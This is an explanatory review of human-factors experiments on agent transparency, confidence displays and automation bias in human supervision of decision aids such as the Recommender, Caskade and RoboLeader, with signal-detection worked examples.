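Stating an assumption helps the participant more than only saying that something is uncertain, because the participant can check the assumption. A participant who has read that the man disappeared hours ago has a reason to reject a plan that depends on finding him quickly. A participant told only that the search time is uncertain would have to work out how that affects the plan.

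Participants had the highest hit and correct rejection rates with the fullest display, and both rates were significantly higher than with reasons alone. Stowers and colleagues also report better calibration in the more transparent conditions, without a significant increase in perceived workload. However, responses were significantly slower with the fullest display than with reasons alone, which the researchers describe as a small loss of efficiency.

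These results show that showing projections and uncertainty together helped people who already had the agent's reasons, but not how much uncertainty contributed by itself. Isolating its effect requires comparing the two fuller displays, and a higher score on the fullest one is weak evidence if the difference could be due to chance. Bhaskara noted that an early report of the experiment ranked the hit rates without giving the statistics needed to judge the ranking.

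The researchers also describe the displays inconsistently. The summary of the 2020 article lists them as basic information, then reasons, then uncertainty, with no separate step for projections. If that were exact, the experiment would not have separated projection from uncertainty. The 2018 review and Bhaskara both describe a separate projection step, and Bhaskara quotes some of its wording, so their account is probably more precise.

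### Why did only the second experiment find slower responses?

The obvious explanation is that participants had more to read. The first experiment showed much of the uncertainty by changing graphics already on the screen, with a short line of text. The second used full statements, including both an uncertainty and an assumption, and put them away from the map, so participants had to read them and then connect them with the vehicles and routes shown above.

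The simplest displays in the two experiments also differed. In the first experiment, the simplest display gave no reasons for the plans, so participants had to work out the plans' strengths themselves. Reading an explanation may have taken about as long as the thinking it replaced. In the second, every display gave reasons. The additional statements gave participants more to consider without saving them as much work, so it would not be surprising if they took longer.

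Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers changed the layout, the wording and the set of conditions together, so the two experiments cannot show which change mattered. The first experiment detected no difference in speed between its displays, but it may have missed a small one.

The harbour operator with a minute to decide can probably take a few extra seconds to catch more bad plans, but someone with ten seconds may need the same information in a form that is quicker to read.

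### What uncertainty does to trust

The experiments also had different results for trust. In the first, trust in the agent's suggestions was highest with the fullest display, which included uncertainty. In the second, it was highest when the display included projections but not uncertainty, and somewhat lower with uncertainty added. The display showed no effect on trust in the agent's analysis in the first experiment, but in the second this trust was highest when the display included uncertainty.

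*Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) reports a similar levelling off in two studies of interfaces that follow the SAT model. Trust rose with transparency, but adding information about uncertainty did not raise it further.

Participants in the second experiment may have judged the agent's honesty about its information separately from the quality of its plans, which would explain the pattern in the results. When an agent reveals its assumptions, people have a reason to trust its analysis but also a reason to doubt a plan that depends on those assumptions. Participants' trust would be well calibrated if they doubted the plans that deserved doubt, but we can't tell whether they did because each rating covered a whole block of missions.

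Different methods may explain part of the disagreement. In the first experiment, the researchers analyzed trust ratings from after the first block, when each participant had seen only one display. They therefore compared trust between different people, although they compared accuracy within the same people. In the second experiment, the researchers tracked trust as it developed and adjusted for any attitudes to automation that participants held before using the agent. People who have seen several displays may also judge each one against the others, which is impossible in the first block.

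The uncertainty statements also differed in content. "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed" describes a difficulty that anyone would face. An assumption that the vehicles will find a missing man quickly sounds more like a guess by the agent, and could reasonably make people more doubtful of its plan. Neither experiment varied only the wording of the statements, so this explanation is a conjecture.

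Showing uncertainty also affected how usable people found the interface. In the first experiment, the two fuller displays scored higher on usability than Level 1, with no difference between them. In the second, usability was highest with projections and lowest when the display also included uncertainty. *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), an evaluation of a vehicle-management interface, similarly found that usability appeared to fall when the interface showed uncertainty, while performance rose and operators relied more on key parts of the interface.

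Designers should therefore be careful about choosing the display that people like best. In the second experiment, that would have meant removing the uncertainty information, even though participants chose most accurately when they could see it. It would be better to find out what made the display unpleasant to use. If the problem was a block of text below the map, moving the warning next to the vehicle might help.

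### How far the results extend

The students had no professional experience supervising vehicles. Trained operators might need less help from the display because they already know what each vehicle can do, or they might make better use of the agent's reasons because they can tell which reasons are bad. The experiments do not show which effect is larger.

The task was also simpler than using the full system, where an operator who rejected the agent's recommendation might have to change a route, replace a vehicle or come up with another play. Participants in the simulation only had to identify the better of two ready-made plans, so their accuracy is little evidence of how well they could revise a plan or create one.

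Neither experiment measured situation awareness, although the SAT model assumes that transparency works by improving the operator's understanding of the agent. Participants may have chosen better because they understood the agent better, or because the display reminded them to check the messages. Bhaskara argued more generally that researchers needed to test awareness and people's mental models directly.

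The agent's mistakes were also unusually easy to learn to spot. It was wrong only when it lacked outside information, and the information on its display was accurate, so a participant could learn to check each plan against the recent messages and ignore other possible problems. A bad input that also corrupts the explanation, like the harbour agent's old weather report, would be harder to catch.

Plan A was wrong so often that participants had good reason to check it every time. Automation bias is more likely when an agent makes only one mistake in several hundred plans, and the experiments do not show whether operators would still read such an agent's explanations.

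## Why better displays raise agreement more than error detection

In the IMPACT experiments, participants who saw more of the agent's reasoning accepted more of its correct plans and rejected more of its wrong ones. Researchers at the University of Western Australia, working with Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, have since run a series of experiments on a similar task and mostly found only the first improvement. With a fuller display, their participants usually accepted more correct plans but rejected about as many wrong ones as they did with a less detailed display.

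### Two vehicles and a Recommender

*Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) describes the current form of the task. The participant chooses one of two unmanned vehicles for each mission. Each vehicle is scored on the time it needs to reach the search area, how easily others could discover it, and how much fuel it uses. Lower scores are better. The screen also shows the weight of each score for that mission. If the weights are 80, 10 and 10 per cent, the participant only has to compare the vehicles on one score, but if they are 40, 40 and 20, the participant has to consider two.

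Four yellow symbols on the map mark environmental factors such as rain or traffic. A factor raises or lowers one of a vehicle's scores by a stated amount, but only if its symbol lies on that vehicle's path. A decision aid called the Recommender calculates the same scores and recommends one vehicle as Plan A. The participant either accepts Plan A or picks the other vehicle, Plan B, and then learns which was right.

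Plan A is correct on 75 to 83 per cent of missions in most of the experiments. Participants, mainly students, practise on 20 missions without the aid and then have 24 to 60 seconds for each decision, depending on the experiment.

### What a wrong plan looks like

Suppose time has a weight of 80 per cent. Vehicle 1 needs 20 minutes to reach the search area and Vehicle 2 needs 24, but a thunderstorm on Vehicle 1's path adds 10 minutes to its trip. Vehicle 2 is therefore the right choice, but the Recommender doesn't account for the storm and lists Vehicle 1 as Plan A.

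The low-transparency display has a table with larger rows for more important scores. It shows that the Recommender correctly gave time the most weight, so the participant sees no sign of the mistake. The high-transparency display adds a bar for each vehicle on each score, with symbols above it for the factors the Recommender counted and the amount it added or subtracted for each. In this mission, Vehicle 1's bar shows 20, has a green border marking it as the better of the two, and has no storm symbol above it. The participant has to compare the bar with the map to notice that the storm was left out.

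The Recommender can also count a factor but get the amount wrong. If it added 3 minutes for the storm instead of 10, the symbol would appear and Vehicle 1 would still look faster, at 23 minutes. If it added 8, the total would be wrong but the Recommender would still choose the right vehicle. The researchers put harmless errors like this into some missions with correct advice so that participants could not rely on rejecting every plan that contained a mistake.

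The Recommender's mistakes appear on the display, unlike the IMPACT agent's, and the map has everything needed to correct them. This might make wrong plans easier to catch, but an absent symbol is easy to overlook, and a wrong plan has the same neat bars and green borders as a correct one.

### Sensitivity and bias

Signal detection theory separates better judgement from a greater readiness to agree. It assumes that each plan seems more or less sound to the operator, who accepts any plan that seems sounder than some cut-off. Correct plans seem sounder on average than incorrect ones, but some incorrect plans seem sounder than some correct ones.

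Sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the average impressions of correct and wrong plans. Response bias, written c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between them. A negative c means that the operator leans towards agreeing. The formulas are:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The false alarm rate is one minus the correct rejection rate. The function z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z is 0 for 50 per cent, about 1 for 84 per cent and about −1 for 16 per cent.

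Suppose an operator does 100 missions with each display, and the advice is correct on 80 of them.

| | Low transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct plans accepted, out of 80** | 70 | 76 |
| **Wrong plans rejected, out of 20** | 12 | 12 |
| **Right decisions, out of 100** | 82 | 88 |
| **Hit rate** | 87.5% | 95% |
| **False alarm rate** | 40% | 40% |
| **d′** | 1.40 | 1.90 |
| **c** | −0.45 | −0.70 |

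For the low display, z is 1.15 for the hit rate and −0.25 for the false alarm rate. Their difference gives a d′ of 1.40, and half their sum, with the sign reversed, gives a c of −0.45.

The high display improves both total accuracy and sensitivity, yet the operator still accepts eight wrong plans. If sensitivity had risen to 1.90 while bias stayed at −0.45, the operator would have accepted 73 or 74 of the correct plans and rejected about 14 of the wrong ones. Because the operator also leaned more towards agreement, they accepted 76 correct plans and rejected only 12 wrong ones.

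Whether this is a bad exchange depends on how harmful each error is. Leaning towards agreement is sensible when most advice is correct. If both errors are equally harmful, the cut-off that produces the most right decisions is the natural logarithm of the ratio of wrong to correct advice, divided by d′. In the example, this is ln(20/80) ÷ 1.90, or −0.73, so the operator's bias with the high display is almost ideal. But accepting a wrong plan might be five times as harmful as rejecting a correct one if, for example, a patrol boat could lose power on its way to intercept a suspicious craft. The ideal c would then be about +0.12, a slight lean towards rejection.

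These measures can also mislead when a rate is 0 or 100 per cent. The function z has no finite value there, so the Australian researchers move such rates inwards by half a mission. An operator who accepted all 100 plans unread would then have a d′ of about 0.5, despite not distinguishing correct plans from wrong ones, because half a mission is a larger share of the 20 wrong plans than of the 80 correct ones. Reading d′ alongside the two rates is therefore safer than reading it alone.

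### What the experiments found

Real results can resemble the invented ones. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) mainly tested whether an aid should state its confidence, but their 131 students also did 100 missions with each display. The high display raised the hit rate from about 86 to 91 per cent, while the correct rejection rate went from 72 to 73. Average d′ rose from 1.81 to 2.15, and c fell from −0.25 to −0.39. Correct decisions were about a second faster, and participants rated their workload slightly lower.

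The correct rejection rate had far more room to improve than the hit rate, so a ceiling on performance does not explain the difference. The students also leaned towards agreement less than was ideal. The Recommender was right 75 per cent of the time, so the ideal response bias (c) for someone with their sensitivity was about −0.5, if both errors were equally serious. The practical concern is that they still accepted more than a quarter of the wrong plans.

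In 2025, Tatasciore and colleagues pooled six of their laboratory's experiments, giving more weight to the more precise results. On average, high transparency improved the hit rate, sensitivity and the speed of correct decisions. It also lowered workload and raised ratings of trust and usability. But it did not significantly improve the correct rejection rate, and it increased the bias towards agreement. Sensitivity rose because participants accepted more correct plans.

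The pool includes two new experiments, which also tested letting participants choose how much to see. The first, with 73 students, found what one would expect if the fuller display had only made the advice more persuasive. The hit rate rose from 88 to 92 per cent and the response criterion c moved from −0.30 to −0.48, but sensitivity did not differ significantly. The researchers suspected that their design was responsible, because they had shown participants the map for six seconds before each piece of advice and had mixed the two displays across missions.

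They removed both features for the second experiment, which had 88 students. The overall test for sensitivity still narrowly missed significance, but the results were closer to those of earlier studies. The high display improved sensitivity among participants in their last block of missions but not among those in their first, which suggests that people need practice before they can use the extra information well.

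Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft report that in an experiment Bhaskara and colleagues published in 2021, greater transparency increased automation bias, lowered the correct rejection rate and reduced sensitivity, so participants caught fewer errors with the fuller display.

This experiment cannot be one of the four earlier ones in the 2025 pool, because all four found higher sensitivity with the fuller display. Including it would have made the average benefit smaller. The pool also comes from one laboratory and one kind of task, so it is better evidence about that kind of task than about transparency in general. *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* found no significant effect of transparency on performance in a task where the situation changed as participants worked. Participants did better with the aid than without it, but worse than the aid would have done alone.

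### When checking seems worth the effort

People can still accept the Recommender's mistakes when its whole calculation is in front of them. The Australian researchers explain this mainly by saying that people look at information when they expect it to be worth the effort, an idea taken from older theories of how operators divide their attention between instruments. On this account, a display can make an error visible without giving anyone a reason to look for it.

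The more often an aid is right, the more time an operator has to spend checking its plans to find each error. If a check takes 10 seconds and always reveals an error when there is one, the operator spends about 29 seconds on checks for each error found when the aid is right 65 per cent of the time. This rises to 100 seconds at 90 per cent and nearly 17 minutes at 99 per cent.

*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) tested how reliability and transparency combine. The 193 participants used an aid, the Recommender, that was reliable on either 65 or 90 per cent of missions. Some saw only its final scores (medium transparency), while others also saw how it calculated them (high transparency). All participants chose a vehicle and judged whether the Recommender's information was accurate.

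The hit rate was clearly lower for the less reliable aid when transparency was medium, but did not differ significantly between the aids when transparency was high. Gegoff and colleagues conclude that transparency removed the disuse that an unreliable aid normally causes. This fits the expected-value account, because people who already have a reason to check can use the calculation to confirm that a particular plan is sound.

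Their definition of a hit was unusually strict, however, because participants had to accept the correct plan and also judge correctly whether the information was accurate. Someone who accepted a good plan but overlooked a harmless error therefore counted as a failure. Some of what the researchers call disuse may thus be a failure to notice harmless errors rather than a rejection of good advice. They found the same effects in the 90 missions that were identical for both aids, so a difference in the missions does not explain the result.

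Transparency did not protect against misuse in the same way. With the high display, participants rejected 76 per cent of the less reliable aid's wrong plans but only 65 per cent of the more reliable aid's. Those who used the more reliable aid with the medium display rejected 67 per cent, so seeing the calculation did not help them catch more errors. Correct decisions were also fastest with the reliable aid and the high display, as one would expect if people were checking less.

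This evidence is weaker than the evidence on disuse. The more reliable aid gave inaccurate information on only 12 of its 120 missions, and its plan was still right on some of those, so each participant had few wrong plans to catch. The effect of reliability on correct rejection did not differ significantly between the two displays. The researchers did not record where people looked, so they could not tell a participant who ignored the graph from one who read it and misunderstood it.

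The SAT model predicts that transparency makes trust follow reliability more closely. In the experiment, participants trusted the 90 per cent aid more than the 65 per cent one, with average ratings of 3.1 and 2.3 out of 5, but the gap was not significantly larger with the high display. They may not have needed the display to judge reliability, because the instructions had described one aid as "only reasonably reliable" and the other as "highly reliable", and they received feedback after every mission.

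### Raising the stakes

If people check when it seems worthwhile, they should check more when a mistake costs more. Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) tested this in *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* by attaching different financial stakes to missions. Participants could pay a small part of their earnings to verify the Recommender's advice with a calculator, so the researchers could measure checking directly.

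On high-risk missions, participants used the calculator more, rejected more of the wrong advice and reported a higher workload. Greater transparency, by contrast, reduced calculator use without making decisions more accurate. It also removed the extra time that participants otherwise spent on high-risk missions.

Loft and colleagues count the reduction in checking as a benefit because participants saved time and effort without losing accuracy. That is fair if the display gave them the same information as the calculator with less effort. But this display would not help a designer who wants operators to catch more errors. In the experiment, only raising the stakes increased the number of errors they caught.

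Raising the stakes may not reliably help either. In the first of the two new experiments by Tatasciore and colleagues, participants also stood to lose more of their bonus on high-risk missions, but this had no detectable effect on how often they correctly rejected wrong plans or asked for the fuller display. The experiment had no calculator, so any extra checking would have been harder to detect, but it should still have led participants to reject more wrong plans.

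### Information without advice

A stronger version of the explanation is that the recommendation itself is the cause, because people who already have an answer may see little value in studying the information behind it. In that case, it might be better to show operators only the information and let them reach their own decision. Earlier experiments could not test this because they always presented the recommendation and the information together.

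In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) showed 142 students either no extra information, the calculated scores, or the scores and the calculation behind them. Each student did 60 missions with a recommendation and 60 without. Those who saw extra information also had to judge, after choosing a vehicle, whether that information had been accurate.

Participants judged the information slightly better when they had no recommendation, with 94 per cent of judgements correct compared with 93 per cent when they had one. The difference was statistically significant and in the direction the explanation predicts, but one more correct judgement in every hundred missions is far too small a difference to suggest that people had stopped reading once they had advice.

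The explanation also predicts that extra information should improve decisions more when there is no recommendation. The researchers found no sign of this. Extra information improved the choice of vehicle when participants had a recommendation, but made no significant difference when they did not. The test comparing these two effects was not significant, so the results do not show that information helps only alongside a recommendation, but they do not support removing the recommendation either.

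Without recommendations, participants also chose the right vehicle less often, on 85 per cent of missions compared with 89 per cent, and took about a second longer to make correct decisions. The Recommender was right on 82.5 per cent of missions, so participants working with it did better than either they or the Recommender would have done alone.

The experiment may understate how much advice discourages checking. Gegoff and colleagues asked participants to judge the information after every mission and then told them whether they were right, which gave them a reason to inspect it even when they had a recommendation. An operator at work would usually have no such prompt, and might look much less closely at the calculation once a recommendation was on the screen.

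However, the same prompt makes it less likely that all misuse came from people not looking. The 2023 participants also had to judge the information on every mission, yet those with the more reliable aid and the fuller display accepted about a third of its wrong plans. Some of them probably looked at the graph and missed the error. If so, making the error more conspicuous might help more than giving further reasons. In the thunderstorm example, a separate check could compare the symbols on the route with those above the bar and add an outlined storm symbol where the Recommender had left one out.

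## Showing how certain the agent is

If people check advice only when it seems worth the effort, an agent could help by marking the advice that most needs checking. An operator with 100 similar-looking plans has to spread their attention across all of them. If the agent marked the 20 it was least sure of, the operator could concentrate on those.

A display can show uncertainty about an input to the plan, about the plan's outcome, or about whether the plan is the right one, and the operator can respond differently to each.

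### Three kinds of uncertainty

"Fog may slow the vehicle" expresses uncertainty about an input, as did some statements in the IMPACT experiments. The operator can try to find out how thick the fog is, or choose a plan that doesn't depend on it. But as Tatasciore and colleagues point out, a statement like this doesn't give the probability that the final advice is right, so the operator still has to work out how closely to check it.

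"The boat will arrive in 6 to 12 minutes" expresses uncertainty about a projected outcome. The operator can compare the range with a deadline and prepare a fallback. *Effects of Probabilistic Risk Situation Awareness Tool (RSAT)* describes an experiment with a display of this kind, which showed the probability of hazardous weather on a flight path. Researchers scored participants by the squared difference between their probability judgements and the actual outcomes. This error was 41 per cent lower with the most accurate version of the tool than with no tool, but only 7 per cent lower with a version closer in accuracy to current weather forecasts.

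An agent can state its confidence in its advice, for example "60 per cent confident that Plan A is best". The operator can use this figure to decide how long to spend checking the plan, or whether to accept the plan when there is no time to check. The figure doesn't show where a mistake might be.

An agent's certainty about its predictions and its certainty about its recommendation can vary independently. Suppose fog will delay every boat in the harbour by the same amount, somewhere between zero and six minutes. The nearer patrol boat would take 6 to 12 minutes to reach a suspicious craft, and the other boat would always take five minutes longer. The agent cannot predict either arrival time well, but it can be nearly certain that the nearer boat would arrive first. On a clear day, it could predict both arrival times to the minute and still have little basis for recommending a boat if it did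 not know whether the commander wanted speed or good pictures.

An agent may calculate its confidence partly from the quality of its inputs. Price (2012), in *Preventing Misuse and Disuse of Automated Systems*, gives the example of a satellite navigation device that bases its confidence on how many satellites it is receiving, how strong their signals are and how old its maps are. Poor inputs can still lead to a good route, so low confidence is a reason to check the advice but not proof that it is wrong.

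### Pilots and icing

Early evidence for showing confidence was encouraging. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested an aid that helped pilots detect and handle ice during flight. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, which Price gives as 70 per cent. The other half saw the aid's confidence on the current trial and the previous four.

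Pilots with the updated information had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely.

However, many pilots reported rejecting all low-confidence advice, even when it was correct. According to Tatasciore and colleagues, the aid was right on 89 per cent of trials when its confidence was high and only 25 per cent when it was low. Rejecting all low-confidence advice was therefore justified three times out of four, so a pilot could benefit from the display without examining individual recommendations.

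The experiment also did not establish how much attention the display required. The pilots had to watch for an equipment failure that happened once per session, and all of them missed it. McGuirl and Sarter took this as a sign that the confidence display added no burden, but Price objects that a test everyone fails cannot reveal a difference between groups.

Other researchers had less success. Price found in her own study that showing an aid's confidence to people choosing a prescription drug plan made no difference to their trust or performance. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* reports that people supervising a drone's search for potholes kept relying on it in bad weather, even though an indicator showed that its reliability had fallen sharply.

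People can also follow a confidence figure closely and still make many mistakes. In *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, Spain and Bliss showed 41 students simulated radar images for one second each, followed by an aid's confidence that the image contained a target. The figures were accurate, so 18 of the 24 images marked "75%" contained one. When the images were clear, students reported a target on about 18 of those 24, but they often picked the wrong images. They reported a target on 63 per cent of the images that had none, compared with 36 per cent without the aid.

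### Confidence labels on 200 missions

Tatasciore and colleagues also tested confidence labels in their 2024 experiment on low- and high-transparency displays. For 67 of the 131 students, each of the 200 recommendations came with the label "highly confident" or "somewhat confident". The researchers explained that these meant 90 and 60 per cent, and the labels were accurate.

| | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected |
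|---|---|---|
| **Students without labels** | 88% | 73% |
| **Students with labels, all missions** | 89% | 72% |
| **"Highly confident" missions only** | 91% | 64% |
| **"Somewhat confident" missions only** | 87% | 74% |

The labels had no overall effect on accuracy, speed, workload or trust, but students did use them. On "somewhat confident" missions, students rejected more of the wrong advice but also more of the correct advice, took longer and rated their workload higher. The labels changed how readily students agreed with the advice (c), but not how well they told correct advice from wrong (d′).

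This result does not support the idea that low confidence prompts useful checking. If it did, the fuller display should have helped most on "somewhat confident" missions, when students had a reason to study the aid's calculation. The researchers found no such interaction. Students may have used the extra time to check without finding more errors, or they may have just hesitated.

The fuller display had a much larger effect than the labels. It raised d′ by 0.39 standard deviations among students without labels and by 0.32 among those with them, conventionally a small-to-medium effect. Its effect on the hit rate was larger, at 0.70 and 0.57 standard deviations. Average d′ differed by only 0.01 between students with and without labels.

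Having nothing else to do may explain why the students did not benefit. Tatasciore and colleagues note that graded alarms, which distinguish a possible problem from a definite one, have helped people who were also busy with a second task. An operator with less time to check might depend more on the label. But there is some evidence in the numbers for another reason.

### Why an accurate label may not help

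In every 100 missions, the aid was "highly confident" 50 times and right on 45 of them. It was "somewhat confident" the other 50 times and right on 30. Three ways of using the aid would give these results:

| Operator's rule | Right decisions, "highly confident" | Right decisions, "somewhat confident" | Total out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accept everything** | 45 | 30 | 75 |
| **Accept "highly", reject "somewhat"** | 45 | 20 | 65 |
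| **Ignore the label and check each plan** | 43 | 41 | 84 |

The last row uses the acceptance and rejection rates of the students without labels. These students already separated right from wrong advice much better than they would have by relying on the label alone, which would have led to 19 fewer right decisions. Relying on the label would even have been worse than accepting all the advice, because "somewhat confident" advice was still right more often than wrong.

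Labels like those in the icing experiment would be more useful. Suppose 70 of 100 recommendations are labelled high confidence and are right 89 per cent of the time, while the other 30 are labelled low confidence and are right 25 per cent of the time. Accepting everything gives about 70 right decisions. Accepting only the high-confidence recommendations gives about 85, provided that the operator knows what to do instead of the rejected advice. That is a gain of 15 for an operator who has no other way to judge the advice, but an operator who already makes 90 right decisions would lose 5 by following the label instead of their own judgement.

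A weaker label can still help an operator who combines it with their own judgement, but only if it adds something they don't already know. The labels in the 2024 experiment did, because the researchers assigned them at random among the correct recommendations and among the wrong ones, so they were unrelated to how easy a mistake was to see. But even perfect use of the labels would have gained the students only one or two right decisions in every hundred, so it is not surprising that they gained nothing measurable. With their d′ of 1.99, and if both kinds of error are equally harmful, the best single cut-off for accepting advice (a c of −0.55) gives about 87.2 right decisions out of 100, and the best cut-off for each label (−1.10 for "highly" and −0.20 for "somewhat") gives about 88.7.

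The calculation changes when one error is more harmful than the other. At 60 per cent confidence, an operator who cannot check the advice should reject it if accepting a wrong plan is more than one and a half times as harmful as rejecting a correct one. At 90 per cent, the operator should reject it only if accepting a wrong plan is more than nine times as harmful. With a label such as "somewhat confident", the operator cannot make this comparison unless they remember from training what number the label stands for.

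### Ships on a collision course

Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, compared two simpler ways of making an aid understandable. One was to explain beforehand what the aid considers, and the other was to show its confidence with each recommendation. Students steered a simulated ship to avoid another, and an aid called Caskade recommended turning left or right. They had learned the rule that a ship should normally turn right and pass behind the other, so they tended to reject advice to turn left even when a left turn was better.

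In the first experiment, the researchers told 72 students that Caskade took the collision rules into account, as well as safety and efficiency. The students accepted 61 per cent of its correct left-turn recommendations, compared with 48 per cent in an earlier experiment without this explanation. Someone who knows that Caskade has considered the rules has less reason to treat a left turn as an oversight. The students also accepted less of its wrong advice, 68 per cent compared with 85 per cent in the earlier experiment. These results support Lyons's suggestion that people can learn some of what they need to know about an agent before using it.

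The experiment had no control group, which weakens the evidence for this. The researchers had also changed Caskade between the two experiments so that it actually took the collision rules into account. Each student received only four wrong recommendations. The article is also inconsistent about safety. Its abstract reports better performance, but its general discussion states that the ships did not pass at a safer distance than in the earlier experiment.

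In the second experiment, all 56 students received similar instructions, but only half saw a confidence figure with each recommendation. Caskade made more mistakes when the two possible turns would leave similar distances between the ships, and the confidence figure was lower on those trials.

| Trials with a recommended turn | Confidence shown | Advice that was right |
|---|---|---|
| **12 difficult** | 65–69% | 59% |
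| **11 moderate** | 70–74% | 73% |
| **9 easy** | 75–80% | 100% |

The figures made no significant difference to compliance, safety or trust. Students who saw them accepted 76 per cent of the correct advice, compared with 75 per cent in the control group. They accepted 61 per cent of the wrong advice, compared with 51 per cent in the control group. The difference for wrong advice could easily be due to chance. But each student saw only eight wrong recommendations, so the experiment is only weak evidence that the figures had no effect on misuse.

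The confidence figures ranked the trials correctly but understated how much they differed in reliability. A difference of 41 percentage points appeared as at most 15 points on the screen. A student who saw "77%" had no way to know that advice with that figure was never wrong. None of the figures was a reason to reject a recommendation outright, since even the least reliable advice was right more often than not.

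Students may also have learned little from the figures. Across both groups, they accepted 81 per cent of recommendations on easy trials but 64 per cent on difficult ones. They could see the ships' paths and received a score after each trial, so they may have noticed for themselves when Caskade was less reliable. Pharmer and colleagues had expected people to rely on the aid more when the problem was hard.

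### Confidence that fits what the operator knows

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020) reports a similar gap between trust and results. When people saw an AI system's confidence, their trust matched that confidence more closely, and they relied on the system more when its confidence was high. But their decisions were no more accurate, possibly because they had too little knowledge that the system lacked.

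Some researchers therefore want to adjust the system's confidence to the person using it. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023) sets out a condition under which a rational person can trust higher-confidence predictions more and still make the best decisions. One way to meet it is multicalibration, which here means that the confidence figures are accurate at every level of the person's own confidence. If the system displays 60 per cent, it should be right 60 per cent of the time both when the person feels sure and when they feel unsure. The displayed figure then already accounts for the person's own confidence, so they can safely follow it.

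*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) tested this with 703 people playing an online card game. The AI's help benefited them more when its confidence fitted better with their own, and adjusting its confidence figures by multicalibration improved both the fit and the benefit. Making this adjustment for the harbour operator would be harder, because the system would need a record of how sure the operator felt about many past plans and which of those plans were right.

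Outside the laboratory, the confidence figure may also be wrong. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) notes that many machine-learning models are overconfident, meaning they are right less often than their confidence implies. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), most participants who had support for judging an AI's confidence recognised when it was too high or too low, and they trusted an overconfident AI less as a result.

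Even a better-calibrated agent can lack information that matters in a particular case. The harbour agent has no record that the no-fly zone was lifted, so it may still calculate high confidence in its detour. The operator who took the port authority's call has the best reason to reject the plan, but a "highly confident" label makes them less likely to check it.

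## RoboLeader: an agent that coordinates other robots

The US Army Research Laboratory built RoboLeader, an agent that directs a team of simpler robots for a human operator. The robots can steer themselves and avoid collisions. RoboLeader collects their information, plans their routes and sends them orders, so the operator deals only with RoboLeader.

This saves the operator a lot of work. In the harbour, keeping three vehicles away from a storm would normally take three separate route changes. With an agent like RoboLeader, the operator would approve one proposal and go back to watching the fuel pier.

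An operator who approves a single proposal doesn't have to study the map, as they would when plotting each route, and may not notice that a storm has already passed. Problems with individual robots also become harder to see. If one drone's faulty sensor reports fog, the operator may see only a recommendation to reroute the whole group, with no sign that it depends on one drone's report.

### Less work, but not always better work

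*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reviews the earlier experiments with RoboLeader. Operators generally found their work easier with the agent, but they did not always use the spare capacity to do other tasks better. In a 2010 experiment by Chen's group, RoboLeader shortened missions but did not improve participants' target detection. Performance also varied with the operator's abilities. People with good spatial ability tended to detect more targets and have better situation awareness, and those who said they could control their attention well coped better with several tasks at once.

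*The Effects of Level of Autonomy on Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-Robot Control* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2013) then studied what happens when RoboLeader does more by itself. Greater autonomy did not always improve operators' awareness or performance, and some aspects of performance were worse at the highest level. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* attributes this to automation bias.

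The 2017 report is more cautious about the cause. Operators may have formed an opinion of the agent early and stopped questioning it, or they may have realised that they knew too little to overrule it. Only the first is complacency, since an operator who knows nothing about the agent's reasons or the alternatives may be sensible to accept its advice. The remedies also differ, because an operator who lacks information needs more of it, but a complacent one may ignore it.

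### The convoy task

Wright and colleagues examined both possibilities in two experiments. Participants supervised a convoy of a drone, a ground robot and a crewed vehicle in which they were supposedly riding. The convoy followed a planned route through a simulated town, and icons on the map marked possible dangers such as a roadside bomb or dense fog. When the convoy approached one, RoboLeader recommended a detour, which the participant accepted or rejected.

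RoboLeader was wrong on two of the six recommendations in each mission. Participants could catch these mistakes by reading messages in which their commander said whether a danger was real or had cleared. But a new message arrived about every 30 seconds, and some were meant for other units. Participants also had to look for hostile people in the vehicles' camera feeds and answer 18 questions about the situation per mission. They had 15 seconds to acknowledge each recommendation, after which the simulation paused until they decided.

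Three groups saw different messages from RoboLeader. The first group saw only that RoboLeader recommended a detour. The second also saw the reason, such as dense fog ahead. The third saw the recommendation, the reason, and how many hours ago RoboLeader had received the information.

Each experiment had 60 participants, 20 in each group, with an average age of 21. Each person completed three half-hour missions and received 12 correct recommendations and 6 wrong ones in total. The researchers excluded five other people who fell asleep during their sessions, so the results leave out the most extreme cases of inattention.

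### Reasons helped people reject bad detours

In the first experiment, participants were told nothing about the alternative route except that it was at least as safe as the original.

| RoboLeader's message | Correct detours accepted | Wrong detours rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No reason** | 93% | 46% | 1.4 | −0.8 |
| **Reason** | 91% | 81% | 2.2 | −0.2 |
| **Reason and age of information** | 94% | 56% | 1.7 | −0.7 |

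The percentages are calculated from the average number of errors per person. The value d′ measures how well people told correct advice from wrong advice, and a more negative c means a stronger lean towards agreeing. Both values are approximate because they are calculated from these group percentages.

Participants who saw only the reason accepted significantly fewer wrong detours than either of the other groups, and about as many correct ones. This reverses the usual Australian result, in which fuller displays helped people accept correct advice but not reject wrong advice.

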